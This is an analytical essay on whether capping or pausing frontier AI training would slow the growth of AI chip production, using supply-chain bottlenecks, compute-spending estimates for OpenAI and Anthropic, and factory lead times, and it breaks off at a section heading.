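# Does restricting frontier AI training slow the growth of AI chip production and interconnect bandwidth?

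## What is being restricted, and why would chip production be affected?

Companies train the largest AI models on AI accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). A frontier training run, which trains a model at or near the largest scale yet attempted, can occupy tens of thousands of these chips for weeks or months. Several proposals to reduce the risks of advanced AI would cap or pause such runs. The effect of such a limit depends in part on whether chip production continues at the planned pace. If it does, developers will have far more computing power when the limit ends than when it began. They will have less than that if the limit also removes a reason to build chips and the networks between them.

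The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised the first possibility in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He thought that a global, lasting and enforced pause could reduce risk significantly, and he wanted it to include "a moratorium on the development and production of some types of computing hardware". He thought a pause on large training runs in the West alone, with no restrictions on new hardware, would have "more ambiguous" effects on risk. The two main downsides he named were faster catch-up growth later, when there would be more hardware, and the movement of AI development to countries with laxer rules.

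A reply under the post, apparently by Remmelt Ellen, who coordinates research on stopping or pausing AI at the training programme AI Safety Camp, disputed that the hardware will arrive regardless. Ellen argued that when AI companies scale up their models, they draw investment into making more and faster chips and connecting them with less delay. Ellen's examples were OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's attempt to get chip factories built with backing from the United Arab Emirates, and Fathom Radiant, a start-up that offered supercomputers joined by optical fibre. In Ellen's view, treating the supply of chips as fixed needlessly weakens the case for restricting AI companies.

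Altman's plans are the more useful example because they directly concerned factories. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that he was in talks with the Emirates and other investors about raising up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. The plan was hard to reconcile with his own earlier argument that moving early would keep the stock of unused computing power small and so make the arrival of powerful AI more gradual. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* argued that nobody can credibly cite the danger of spare hardware as a reason for haste while trying to raise hardware investment by orders of magnitude. Altman later described a different goal, a "factory" that would produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week, which includes power and buildings as well as chips.

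The report describes talks, which may not lead to a working factory, but it does show that the head of a leading AI company wanted many more chips than he expected the industry to make on its own. It doesn't show how many he wanted for training the next model and how many for inference (running trained models to answer requests or do work). A limit on training affects only the chips used for training, so Ellen's argument holds only if he wanted a large number for that purpose.

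Christiano and Ellen can both be right if factories keep adding chips during a pause, but more slowly. Christiano's catch-up requires only that developers have more hardware at the end of the pause than at the start, and Ellen's argument requires only that they have less than they would have had without it. In that case, their dispute is about how much the pause slows chip production.

People often discuss this question in terms of "hardware overhang", meaning existing computing power that nobody yet uses for larger training runs but that developers could use quickly if a restriction ended. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that progress would be rapid after a restriction only if the policy ended suddenly and developers could recover most of the lost ground. Some people once went further and argued that developers should race ahead so that no overhang could form, a view that *Isn't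 it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* explains and rejects. Christiano did not hold this view, and wrote that in an ideal world the safest course would be to pause at once.

### How companies make AI chips and join them together

An accelerator begins as a silicon wafer, a disc 300 millimetres across. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by others, prints circuits onto it layer by layer over months. The processors in leading accelerators are nearly as large as a lithography machine can expose in one shot, so a wafer holds only about sixty of them, and some of those are defective.

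A processor of this kind needs very fast memory beside it, because training consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and the processor sits idle whenever the numbers arrive late. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this problem by stacking thin memory chips and running thousands of vertical connections through the stack. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it.

Advanced packaging is the step that joins processor and HBM in one unit. In TSMC's main version, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), the company mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of very fine wiring, and then fixes that layer to a base that carries power and signals. Packaging lines use different machines from the ones that print wafers, and HBM comes from different companies altogether. The number of finished accelerators is therefore the smallest of three quantities:

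accelerators = min(good processors, HBM stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator, packaging slots)

Suppose that in some period suppliers can make one million processors, 900,000 packages and six million HBM stacks. Each accelerator needs eight stacks, so memory limits output to 750,000 accelerators. If customers have ordered 1.2 million, the 450,000 orders that suppliers cannot fill at current prices are excess demand. A restriction that removed 300,000 orders would shrink the backlog, but suppliers would still ship 750,000 accelerators. Current production would have to fall only if orders dropped below 750,000.

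Server makers then mount the accelerators on boards with ordinary processors, power supplies and cooling. Inside a server or rack, a scale-up network joins the chips with very fast links so that they work almost as one machine. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack, announced in 2024, puts 72 GPUs on one such network, and each GPU can send about 900 gigabytes per second to the others. A scale-out network joins racks and buildings into a cluster through network cards, switches and, over longer distances, optical fibre. A 400-gigabit scale-out link carries 50 gigabytes per second, one eighteenth of what each GPU can send within the NVL72 rack. Training needs both networks because each chip handles only part of the model or data, and the chips have to combine their results repeatedly before continuing.

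Engineers judge a link by two separate measures. Interconnect bandwidth is the amount of data per second that chips can exchange, and latency is the delay before data sent by one chip reaches another. To a first approximation,

transfer time = latency + (amount of data ÷ bandwidth)

Light takes about five microseconds to travel through a one-kilometre fibre. If the fibre carries 100 gigabytes per second and we ignore the delay in switches, a 10-gigabyte block takes about a tenth of a second to cross, so doubling the bandwidth roughly halves the time. A 10-kilobyte message takes 5.1 microseconds, of which 5 are latency, so doubling the bandwidth saves only about one per cent. Ellen wrote about latency. Over long distances, it is easier to buy more bandwidth than lower latency, because a supplier can lay more fibres or send more data down each one, but the speed of light sets a minimum delay.

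Spending on AI reaches these suppliers through a chain of separate decisions. An AI company plans its next models and services, then orders servers or rents them from a cloud provider. The provider orders accelerators from a designer such as Nvidia, and the designer books wafers, memory and packaging. Suppliers must commit money to new factories long before those factories produce anything. According to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, Nvidia's earnings in 2025 alone could have covered all of TSMC's capital spending over the previous three years. Much of what AI companies pay for chips therefore stays with the designer, and TSMC expands according to its own forecast of future orders. A restriction on training would slow factory construction to the extent that it lowered that forecast.

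### Five kinds of restriction

"Pausing AI" can mean measures that bear on chips in quite different ways. A training compute cap is a legal or agreed limit on the number of operations that a developer may use to train one model. That number follows from the size and speed of the cluster:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

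A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieving 40 per cent of that, performs about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Under a cap of 10²⁶, its owner would have to stop the training run after 29 days. The owner could then train a second model below the cap or use the whole cluster for inference. Such a rule doesn't limit how many chips a company may own. Christiano mentioned a gentler variant, in which governments limit how fast the effective training compute of frontier models grows. Effective compute also accounts for better algorithms, which get more out of each operation.

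A pause on developing more capable models restricts more of a company's work. It can cover research on algorithms and further training of existing models, which may improve a system without a large new training run. It can also be conditional. In a responsible scaling policy, the subject of Christiano's post, a developer states in advance which dangerous capabilities would require it to stop until it has particular protections in place. Under either form, existing models and the chips that run them stay in service unless the rule also bans using those models.

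Governments can also limit data centres by refusing permits, capping their size or rationing their electricity. This affects both training and inference, since accelerators need power and cooling to run. If only one country does this, buyers can install their chips in another.

A limit on who may buy chips excludes certain customers, usually by country, but doesn't cap the total number sold. In the LessWrong discussion of Christiano's post, one participant thought that politically realistic controls of this sort could gain significant time, or could provide leverage by offering access to hardware in return for regulation and international verification. The manufacturer loses sales only if nobody else wants the chips that the excluded customers would have bought.

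The last kind limits production itself, through a ceiling on the number of accelerators, a ban on certain designs, or a halt to new factories. Christiano's hardware moratorium is of this kind, but it also covers development. Limiting development matters because a factory that makes the same number of chips each year still adds computing power faster if each new design is more powerful than the last.

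### Output, capacity and use

Each of these measures could change how many AI chips factories make now, how fast their capacity to make more is growing, and what owners do with the chips they have. People debating the measures often treat these three effects as one. An example with invented figures shows the difference. Suppose developers start with 100 units of installed compute, the total computing power of the AI chips in service. Factories make chips totaling 50 units in the first year and plan to double output every year after that, and no chips wear out.

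| What happens after the restriction | Made in year 1 | Made in year 2 | Made in year 3 | Installed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 50 | 100 | 200 | 450 |
| Owners move chips from training to inference | 50 | 100 | 200 | 450 |
| Suppliers stop expanding | 50 | 50 | 50 | 250 |
| Suppliers halve output and stop expanding | 25 | 25 | 25 | 175 |

Moving chips to inference is an example of redirection, which means shifting chips or factory capacity to another use, buyer or country. It may greatly slow frontier training, but it doesn't change production, and the 450 units remain available for training when the restriction ends. In the two cases where suppliers cut back, they produce less than they otherwise would have, but installed compute still grows from 100 units to 250 or 175. Those rows show both Christiano's "more hardware" and Ellen's lost investment.

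If suppliers stop expanding, they still make 50 units in the first year, as many as they would have made otherwise, because any capacity they decided to add would not have produced chips until the second year. Steady shipments soon after a pause are therefore weak evidence that the pause had no effect on production. Cancelled factory plans would be a better sign of slower growth to come. A short dip in shipments is also weak evidence of slower growth, since buyers may only be using up their stocks while construction continues.

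A binding production limit slows output or its growth by definition. The other four measures first affect how chips are used, where they are or who owns them. They slow production only if total orders from the remaining buyers fall far enough to change what suppliers make or build. For example, if a rule excludes a Chinese buyer and an American cloud company buys the chips instead, the rule has redirected them. If no one else buys them and Nvidia orders fewer wafers as a result, the rule has slowed production.

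Factories can also be redirected, which makes one case harder to classify. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, the industry was already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mainly for video games, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and chip factories could easily switch to new designs. If AI orders fell and TSMC used the same lines to make phone processors, AI chip output would drop, so production in the sense that matters here would have slowed. But TSMC would still have the machines and could return them to making accelerators far sooner than it could build a new factory.

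## How much of the demand for AI chips comes from frontier training?

Frontier training runs use a small share of the world's AI chips, probably less than a tenth. Inference and the experiments that lead up to these runs each use much more.

### What developers use their chips for

A final training run produces the model that a company releases. Before that run, the company does smaller trial runs, tests new algorithms, makes synthetic training data, and trains whole models that it never releases. Companies rarely publish how they divide their computing between these uses and inference, so estimates come from stock-market filings, leaked accounts, and calculations based on what is known about each model.

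At Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of three companies' research and development (R&D) computing went to final runs. For two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they took total R&D compute spending from the documents that the companies published before selling shares in Hong Kong. For OpenAI they used an earlier Epoch estimate. They then worked out what the final runs cost from the number of operations each released model needed:

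cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second per chip × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Central estimates of the final training runs' share of R&D compute spending are 9.6 per cent for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 per cent for Z.ai and 22.6 per cent for MiniMax. These estimates assume that chips achieve roughly 15 to 35 per cent of their peak speed in the main phase of training and that an hour on one chip costs $1.50 to $3.00. The calculation was run 50,000 times with different values to see how much these guesses could change the answer.

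The estimates have wide margins of error. About 40 per cent of MiniMax's total came from a single model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's figure to 12.2 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 6.4 to 23.5. Denain and Wu also warn that they measured spending, not operations. Failed jobs and debugging leave chips idle more often during experiments, so experiments account for a smaller share of operations than of spending. Spending is the better measure of demand for chips because it includes the idle ones, which someone also had to buy.

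Reinforcement learning makes the boundary between training and inference less clear. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, and the developer adjusts it to favour the attempts that succeed. The chips spend much of their time generating attempts, which is the same work as inference. Denain and Wu count reinforcement learning as part of the final run if it went into a released model and as research if it was an experiment. A cap that counted only the earlier phase, in which a model learns from a large body of existing data, would miss both kinds of reinforcement learning.

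OpenAI's total compute includes inference as well as R&D. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference compute in 2024. Adding this to about $5 billion of R&D compute gives a rough split of 7 per cent for final training runs, 67 per cent for other R&D and 26 per cent for inference.

The best recent figures come from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which published its accounts in October 2026 before listing on the stock market. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of the year, and only $2.38 billion of that (27 per cent) went on serving paying customers. The outlet estimates that free access to Claude cost at most another $640 million. The rest, at least 66 per cent, went on training, research and Anthropic's own use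 of Claude, up from about 52 per cent a year earlier. Anthropic doesn't report final training runs separately. If these runs take the same share of its R&D as at the three companies above, they account for 6 to 15 per cent of its computing.

Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool, so these percentages depend partly on how it assigns the chips' cost to each use, which it doesn't disclose. Internal use also includes staff using Claude for ordinary office work, which would continue if research halted.

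At OpenAI, by contrast, R&D's share of compute spending seems to have fallen from about three quarters in 2024 to a little over half in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* gives a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025. Total compute spending that year was probably near $17 billion, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes a commitment of about $50 billion for 2026 as roughly triple the previous year's budget. The 2025 share relies on a projection and a rounded ratio, so I trust the direction of the change more than its size.

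Research also uses more and more inference. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents (finished models that write and test software), valued at customer prices, has recently been doubling about every month. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* describes a scenario in which a leading company in 2027 uses 35 per cent of its computing for research experiments, 20 per cent for synthetic data and 5 to 10 per cent for running AI systems that automate research. A halt to capability research would therefore have to specify whether a company may use its existing models to do research.

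### Who pays for the chips

Developers rent many of their chips from companies that own data centres. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' expected capital expenditure for the year at nearly $700 billion. Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* (2026), citing Reuters, gives a breakdown in Swedish kronor that converts to roughly $220 billion for Amazon, $200 billion for Google's parent Alphabet, $170 billion for Microsoft and $140 billion for Meta. The trend reported in June in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) leads to more than $1 trillion in 2027. Analysts expected a similar sum that year for those four companies and Oracle, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Some of this money pays for buildings, power and the upkeep of older systems rather than chips.

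Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) estimates that the five best-resourced AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI used an estimated 10 to 15 per cent. Epoch counts chips by user rather than owner, so a chip that Amazon owns and Anthropic rents counts as Anthropic's (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026).

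The other half or more is split among the cloud companies' other services and customers, smaller developers, Chinese firms and governments. Epoch's count of the five developers doesn't break this remainder down. Understanding AI cites an Epoch estimate that over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute is in the United States, which leaves less than 30 per cent for all other countries, including China. China's six leading AI firms also have less revenue to spend on chips, since they earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

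OpenAI and Anthropic account for a larger share of new orders than of existing chips, because they are growing faster than the rest. Epoch AI's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If a developer uses 12 of the world's 100 units of compute and triples its use in a year, while the world total rises to 250, it takes 24 of the 150 new units, or 16 per cent.

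Their contracts also support a good deal of the cloud companies' spending. By November 2026 Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). About $69.8 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $447.5 billion before the end of 2030 (CNN Chile, *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*, 2026).

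We can't compare such payments directly with capital expenditure, because the equipment's owner pays for it upfront and recovers the cost over several years. Suppose, for illustration, that an owner charges $30 billion a year for five years for equipment that cost $100 billion. At that ratio, OpenAI's $50 billion for 2026 and Anthropic's $69.8 billion would together support about $400 billion of equipment. That is more than half of what the four largest spenders plan to invest in 2026, although the owners would have bought the equipment over more than one year.

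Most of these contracts would remain in force under a restriction on training. Anthropic must pay minimum sums to Google and Amazon whether or not it uses the capacity. But either side can end its deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice after the first months of 2027. Reuters reported in September that about 80 per cent of an earlier total of $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Under a cap, a company with contracts like these would still pay for its chips and would have a strong reason to use them for other work. The cap would first affect contracts the company had not yet signed.

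### What a cap and a halt would remove

In an invented example, final training runs use 10 per cent of computing, experiments use 40 per cent and inference uses 50 per cent. A rule that ended final runs would remove 10 per cent of use. A halt to all capability research would also end the experiments, removing 50 per cent. A real cap would remove less than 10 per cent, since developers could still train models below the limit.

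The sourced figures make the gap larger in most cases. The last row of the table is calculated as if the five leading developers used half of all AI chips, which is probably too high, and each divided its computing as Anthropic does. It also leaves out research by everyone else, although others certainly do some.

| Percentage of computing | Final runs (removed by a cap) | Other R&D | Inference and other uses | All R&D (removed by a halt) |
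|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented split | 10 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 7 | 67 | 26 | 74 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 6–15 | 51–60 | 34 | 66 |
| All AI chips, on the assumptions above | 3–7 | 26–30 | 67 | 33 |

New orders would fall by more than these shares in the first year, because companies could use the freed chips in place of new ones. If 100 units of compute are in service and buyers want 250 a year later, they order 150. A halt that removes 33 per cent of the planned use reduces the total they need to about 167 units, so they order 67, a fall of 55 per cent. A cap on final runs, which removes 3 to 7 per cent of use, cuts first-year orders by 5 to 12 per cent. From the second year, the freed chips are all in use, and orders are below the old plan by the same percentage as use is.

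This calculation holds everything else fixed, but both rules would also change companies' demand for inference. There are reasons to expect either an increase or a decrease.

### Customers who are waiting for capacity

Anthropic told investors that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more customer demand than its chips could serve. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $5.0 billion, about half of its computing bill, on short-term contracts, at much higher prices than under its multi-year deals. Since it was paying extra for chips at short notice, it could clearly use any that a cap on frontier training freed. It might give up the expensive rentals first, but their owners would then offer those chips to somebody else.

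A developer can move chips from training to inference within hours. In October 2025, Claude was running on a million of Amazon's Trainium 2 processors. Most of them did inference, but Anthropic used some for training runs in the evening and paused those runs during the day, when customers were busier (Albergotti, *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, 2025).

Waiting customers would take more or less time to fill the freed chips depending on how much computing the rule frees. If Anthropic had moved everything in its training, research and internal-use category to paying customers in the first half of 2026, it could have served them with about 3.5 times as much computing. Moving only the final training runs would have increased the computing for customers by between a quarter and a little over a half.

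Epoch estimated in June that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, was growing about tenfold a year while supply grew three- to fourfold, so the ratio of demand to supply was roughly tripling each year. If demand from Anthropic's customers followed that trend, they would fill the chips freed from final training runs within two to five months, and the chips freed from all research in a little over a year. Epoch later found that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. If supply grows 4.6-fold a year, customers would take up to seven months to fill the chips from final runs and more than a year and a half to fill those from all research.

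A restriction on final runs alone would thus leave few chips idle for long. But the estimate assumes that demand keeps growing tenfold a year, as it did while developers were releasing better models every few months.

### Orders that depend on better models

AI companies order chips for customers they don't yet have. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $68 billion a year. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's five largest computing deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the capacity. To recover what it has promised to spend, Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Lenders have also counted on future revenue. They provided nearly $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's data centres and agreed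 to much of it before the company's revenue surged, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

If those revenue forecasts depend on better models, a rule that stops models from improving would lower the forecasts, and the company would order fewer chips for both training and inference. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called computing capacity the company's greatest business dilemma and warned that buying too much could overstretch its finances. A buyer in that position would presumably cut its next order quickly if it expected slower growth.

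It is much harder to say how far customers' spending depends on better models. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Better models may have caused this growth, or customers may have found more uses for the models they already had. Anthropic's figures show that its existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier, but those customers had also received several new models in that time, so the figures don't separate the two explanations.

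In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45 per cent in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second. He thinks growth slowed mainly because Anthropic's models temporarily got worse relative to its rivals' models. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. (He also mentions claims of a seasonal dip.) If he is right, customers respond to model quality. But a customer who leaves Anthropic for OpenAI still creates demand for chips, and a cap that held back every developer would leave none of them behind the others. The episode is therefore weak evidence about total demand.

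Mowshowitz also reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Under a general halt, the rivals couldn't use AI to improve AI either, but investors who had funded that plan might still want their money back.

A cap on final runs and a halt to research would differ most in their effect on customers' expectations. Epoch estimated that OpenAI used less computing for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, while its R&D spending was rising. Developers can evidently release a new flagship model without a larger final run by putting more work into reinforcement learning and experiments. Customers could therefore reasonably keep expecting better models under a cap, at least for some time, but not under a halt.

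Use of existing models might still grow after a halt. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, so it could have cut prices a lot and still covered that cost. If its models stopped improving, competitors would catch up and probably force it to lower prices. Customers would then send more requests, which would take more chips to serve. The number of chips in use could rise for a while even as revenue fell, but investors would become less willing to pay for new ones.

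The same example, with a plan to grow from 100 units of compute to 250, can show both effects together. Final training runs take 5 per cent of the planned compute, all R&D takes 33 per cent, and inference and other uses take the rest. Suppliers can deliver the 150 new units, but customers want another 20 (an invented figure) that suppliers can't make in time.

| Units of compute | Cap on final runs | Halt to all capability research |
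|---|---|---|
| New units wanted, including the 20 that suppliers can't make | 170 | 170 |
| Use that the rule removes | −12.5 | −82.5 |
| Orders if other demand stays the same | 157.5 | 87.5 |
| Orders if inference and other uses fall 10 per cent below plan | 141 | 71 |

Under the cap, suppliers still sell all 150 units unless planned inference and other uses fall by more than about 4.5 per cent. If no customers were waiting, the cap would cut sales by 8 per cent. The halt cuts sales by 42 per cent even if nobody changes their expectations, and by 53 per cent if inference and other uses fall 10 per cent below plan.

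## How does chip production respond when demand changes?

When a restriction on training removes orders for AI chips, suppliers can sell those chips to waiting customers until the queue runs out. After that, the effect depends on how quickly suppliers can change their plans. They can change what existing factories make within months, but adding machines or packaging lines takes one to two years, and building a new factory takes from under two years to about five. A restriction could therefore leave this year's output unchanged but reduce what suppliers can make three years later.

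### Existing factories and added lines

In the first few months after demand changes, suppliers can do little more than run the machines they have, and even a sudden change in orders takes time to affect deliveries. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains its estimates of chip components, assumes that TSMC finishes a processor wafer about ten weeks before Nvidia sells the accelerator, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. TSMC spends months making the wafer before that, so if Nvidia stopped ordering wafers tomorrow, finished accelerators would probably keep arriving for several months.

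Nvidia's inventory could further delay the effect of lower demand on chip production. In January 2026 the company held materials, half-finished chips and finished products that had cost $21.4 billion. It could let this inventory grow for a while after its customers slowed their purchases.

Adding machines to an existing factory takes about two years, according to Epoch AI. Most of the equipment comes from the Dutch company ASML, which needs 12 to 18 months to deliver it. The factory then has to install the machines and reduce the number of defective chips.

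Packaging capacity has grown quickly. TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, but industry estimates collected by Epoch AI put it at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Analysts expected 90,000 to 110,000 by the end of 2026. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), but the shortage eased during 2025 as TSMC expanded. Memory then became the scarcest component, and Epoch AI reports that the industry expects this to last through 2027.

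### Why published lead times for a factory differ

Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, *GATE* (2025), puts the time from the start of a chip factory's construction to production at 1.6 to 2.2 years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three to five years for building one, as did its predecessor, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). Most of the difference comes from the point at which each estimate starts counting.

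The shorter figure comes from 635 factories built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, found that they took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. *GATE* takes its range from the regional averages, which ran from 584 days in Japan to 781 in South-East Asia. But the data exclude time spent on permits and planning, as well as extensions to existing factories. VerWey put the usual time to build a factory at two to four years.

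A chip factory takes about 20 months to build in Taiwan, 34 in Europe and 38 in the United States, according to Semiconductor Digest. These figures follow Exyte, an engineering company that builds chip factories, in counting from permits and design to the first wafers. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the American delay to slow permits and to builders who don't work round the clock. Epoch AI estimates that a new leading-edge factory takes four to five years, counting from when investors can credibly promise the money to somewhere between the first chips and full output.

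| Estimate | Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerWey, worldwide average, 1990–2020 | Construction begins | Production begins | 1.9 |
| VerWey, United States, 2010–2020 | Construction begins | Production begins | 2.5 |
| Exyte, Taiwan | Permits and design | First wafers | 1.7 |
| Exyte, United States | Permits and design | First wafers | 3.2 |
| Epoch AI, new leading-edge factory | Credible promise to invest | Between first chips and full output | 4–5 |
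| International AI Safety Report | Not specified | Not specified | 3–5 |

For a restriction, the relevant lead time is from the decision to add capacity to the first output. In Taiwan this can be less than two years. In October 2026 TSMC announced another factory in Tainan for its 3-nanometre process, one of its most advanced. It expected volume production in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months after the announcement, though it presumably made the decision earlier. In Arizona it had finished constructing its second factory building and was installing machines, but didn't expect volume production until the third quarter of 2027. Both production dates come from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026).

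Lead times also grow with the size of the investment. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year. A company that needs less than $30 million of computing can rent it almost at once. Buying up to $1 billion of GPUs takes about half a year, and a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. A project of $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three years because it needs a very large data centre and perhaps a power plant. At about $300 billion, existing factories can't supply enough chips, and a new factory takes four to five years.

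Epoch AI argued that investors facing such sums would rather spend in steps and see what each step earns, so longer lead times slow the whole process. At the time, OpenAI had about $15 billion of computing, growing 2.2-fold a year. If that trend continued, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, or about 2035 after allowing for lead times.

The one-year figure is a rough guess. Elsewhere, the same article estimates eight months per tenfold increase and calls four months plausible. It also mentions that xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a project of that size typically takes up to two years. OpenAI's spending plan for 2026, at about three times the previous year's, exceeds the trend that Epoch extended.

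If a restriction on training raised doubts about long-term demand, it should stop companies from starting new chip factories well before it stopped anyone from renting chips, because a factory started now depends on demand in 2030 far more than next month's GPU rental does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects chip supply to limit AI companies but probably not to stop them from scaling before 2030, if investment continues. A restriction on training could reduce that investment.

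### How many orders can disappear before output falls

Suppose customers order r times as many chips as suppliers can make, and a restriction removes a share s of those orders. Then

remaining orders = r × (1 − s) × capacity

Suppliers keep every line busy as long as the remaining orders at least equal capacity. Output falls only if r × (1 − s) is less than 1, which means

s > 1 − 1/r

If orders are three times capacity, suppliers can lose two thirds of them before making fewer chips. If orders exceed capacity by only a tenth, production falls once suppliers lose more than 9 per cent of orders.

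If other demand stayed the same, a cap on final training runs would remove about 5 to 12 per cent of first-year orders, and a halt to all capability research would remove about 55 per cent. These percentages assume no backlog and would be somewhat smaller with one. The table applies the 12 and 55 per cent reductions to different values of r.

| Orders ÷ capacity (r) | Loss of orders that suppliers can absorb | Output after losing 12% of orders | Output after losing 55% of orders |
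|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.3 | 23% | 100% | 59% |
| 1.1 | 9% | 97% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 88% | 45% |

The cap hardly affects output in any row where there is a backlog. For the halt, everything depends on how large the backlog is.

### Did customers want three times what TSMC could make?

Early in 2026, TSMC chief executive C.C. Wei told investors that the company's most advanced lines could meet only about a third of customers' demand. Maruccia reports this in *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom* and cites a report from The Information that TSMC had refused to make more AI chips for Nvidia and for Broadcom, which helps Google produce its TPUs. If we take Wei's statement literally, r is 3, and even a halt to all capability research would leave the lines full.

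I doubt that r was that high. TSMC's lines also make chips for phones and PCs, so the ratio covers more than AI. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that AI chips would take just under 60 per cent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026). If orders for these lines were three times capacity and other customers wanted only the 40 per cent they were getting, AI customers wanted 260 per cent of capacity, more than four times what they received. Computing power sold has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, so filling those orders would have taken around a year and a half of growth all at once. AI customers couldn't have used that many processors, because there wasn't enough HBM for them. Wei's ratio may well include chips that customers wanted for later years.

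Duplicate orders probably inflate it too. An AI company that needs 100,000 accelerators but doesn't trust any one supplier to deliver them might ask for 100,000 Nvidia GPUs and also for 100,000 TPUs, planning to take whichever come first. Nvidia and Broadcom would each pass the request on to TSMC, which would then see demand for 200,000. Even with a single order, a buyer that expects to receive only a third of what it asks for has a reason to ask for three times what it needs.

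Dividing the reported ratio by the average number of chips ordered for each chip buyers really want corrects for this. If buyers order two chips for every one they want, a reported ratio of 3 becomes 1.5, and suppliers can absorb a 33 per cent fall in demand instead of 67 per cent. If they order two and a half, the ratio becomes 1.2 and suppliers can absorb only a 17 per cent fall. Outsiders can't easily tell how common duplicate orders are. Buyers would also cancel duplicates first, since they don't need a second place in the queue once it gets shorter. Reported demand could therefore collapse after a restriction even if real demand had fallen only a little.

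There is better evidence that r was above 1 in mid-2026. SemiAnalysis expected demand for TSMC's 3-nanometre lines to exceed their normal capacity in the second half of the year, and shortages to last at least two years. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, July 2026) reported that advanced wafers and CoWoS packaging were both still scarce and that orders were spilling over to other manufacturers. These manufacturers would probably lose work first if demand fell, since customers who had turned to them only because TSMC was full could go back.

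If r was between 1.1 and 1.5, capping final runs would have had little or no effect on current output, while halting research would have cut it by roughly a third to a half.

### Why investment can fall first

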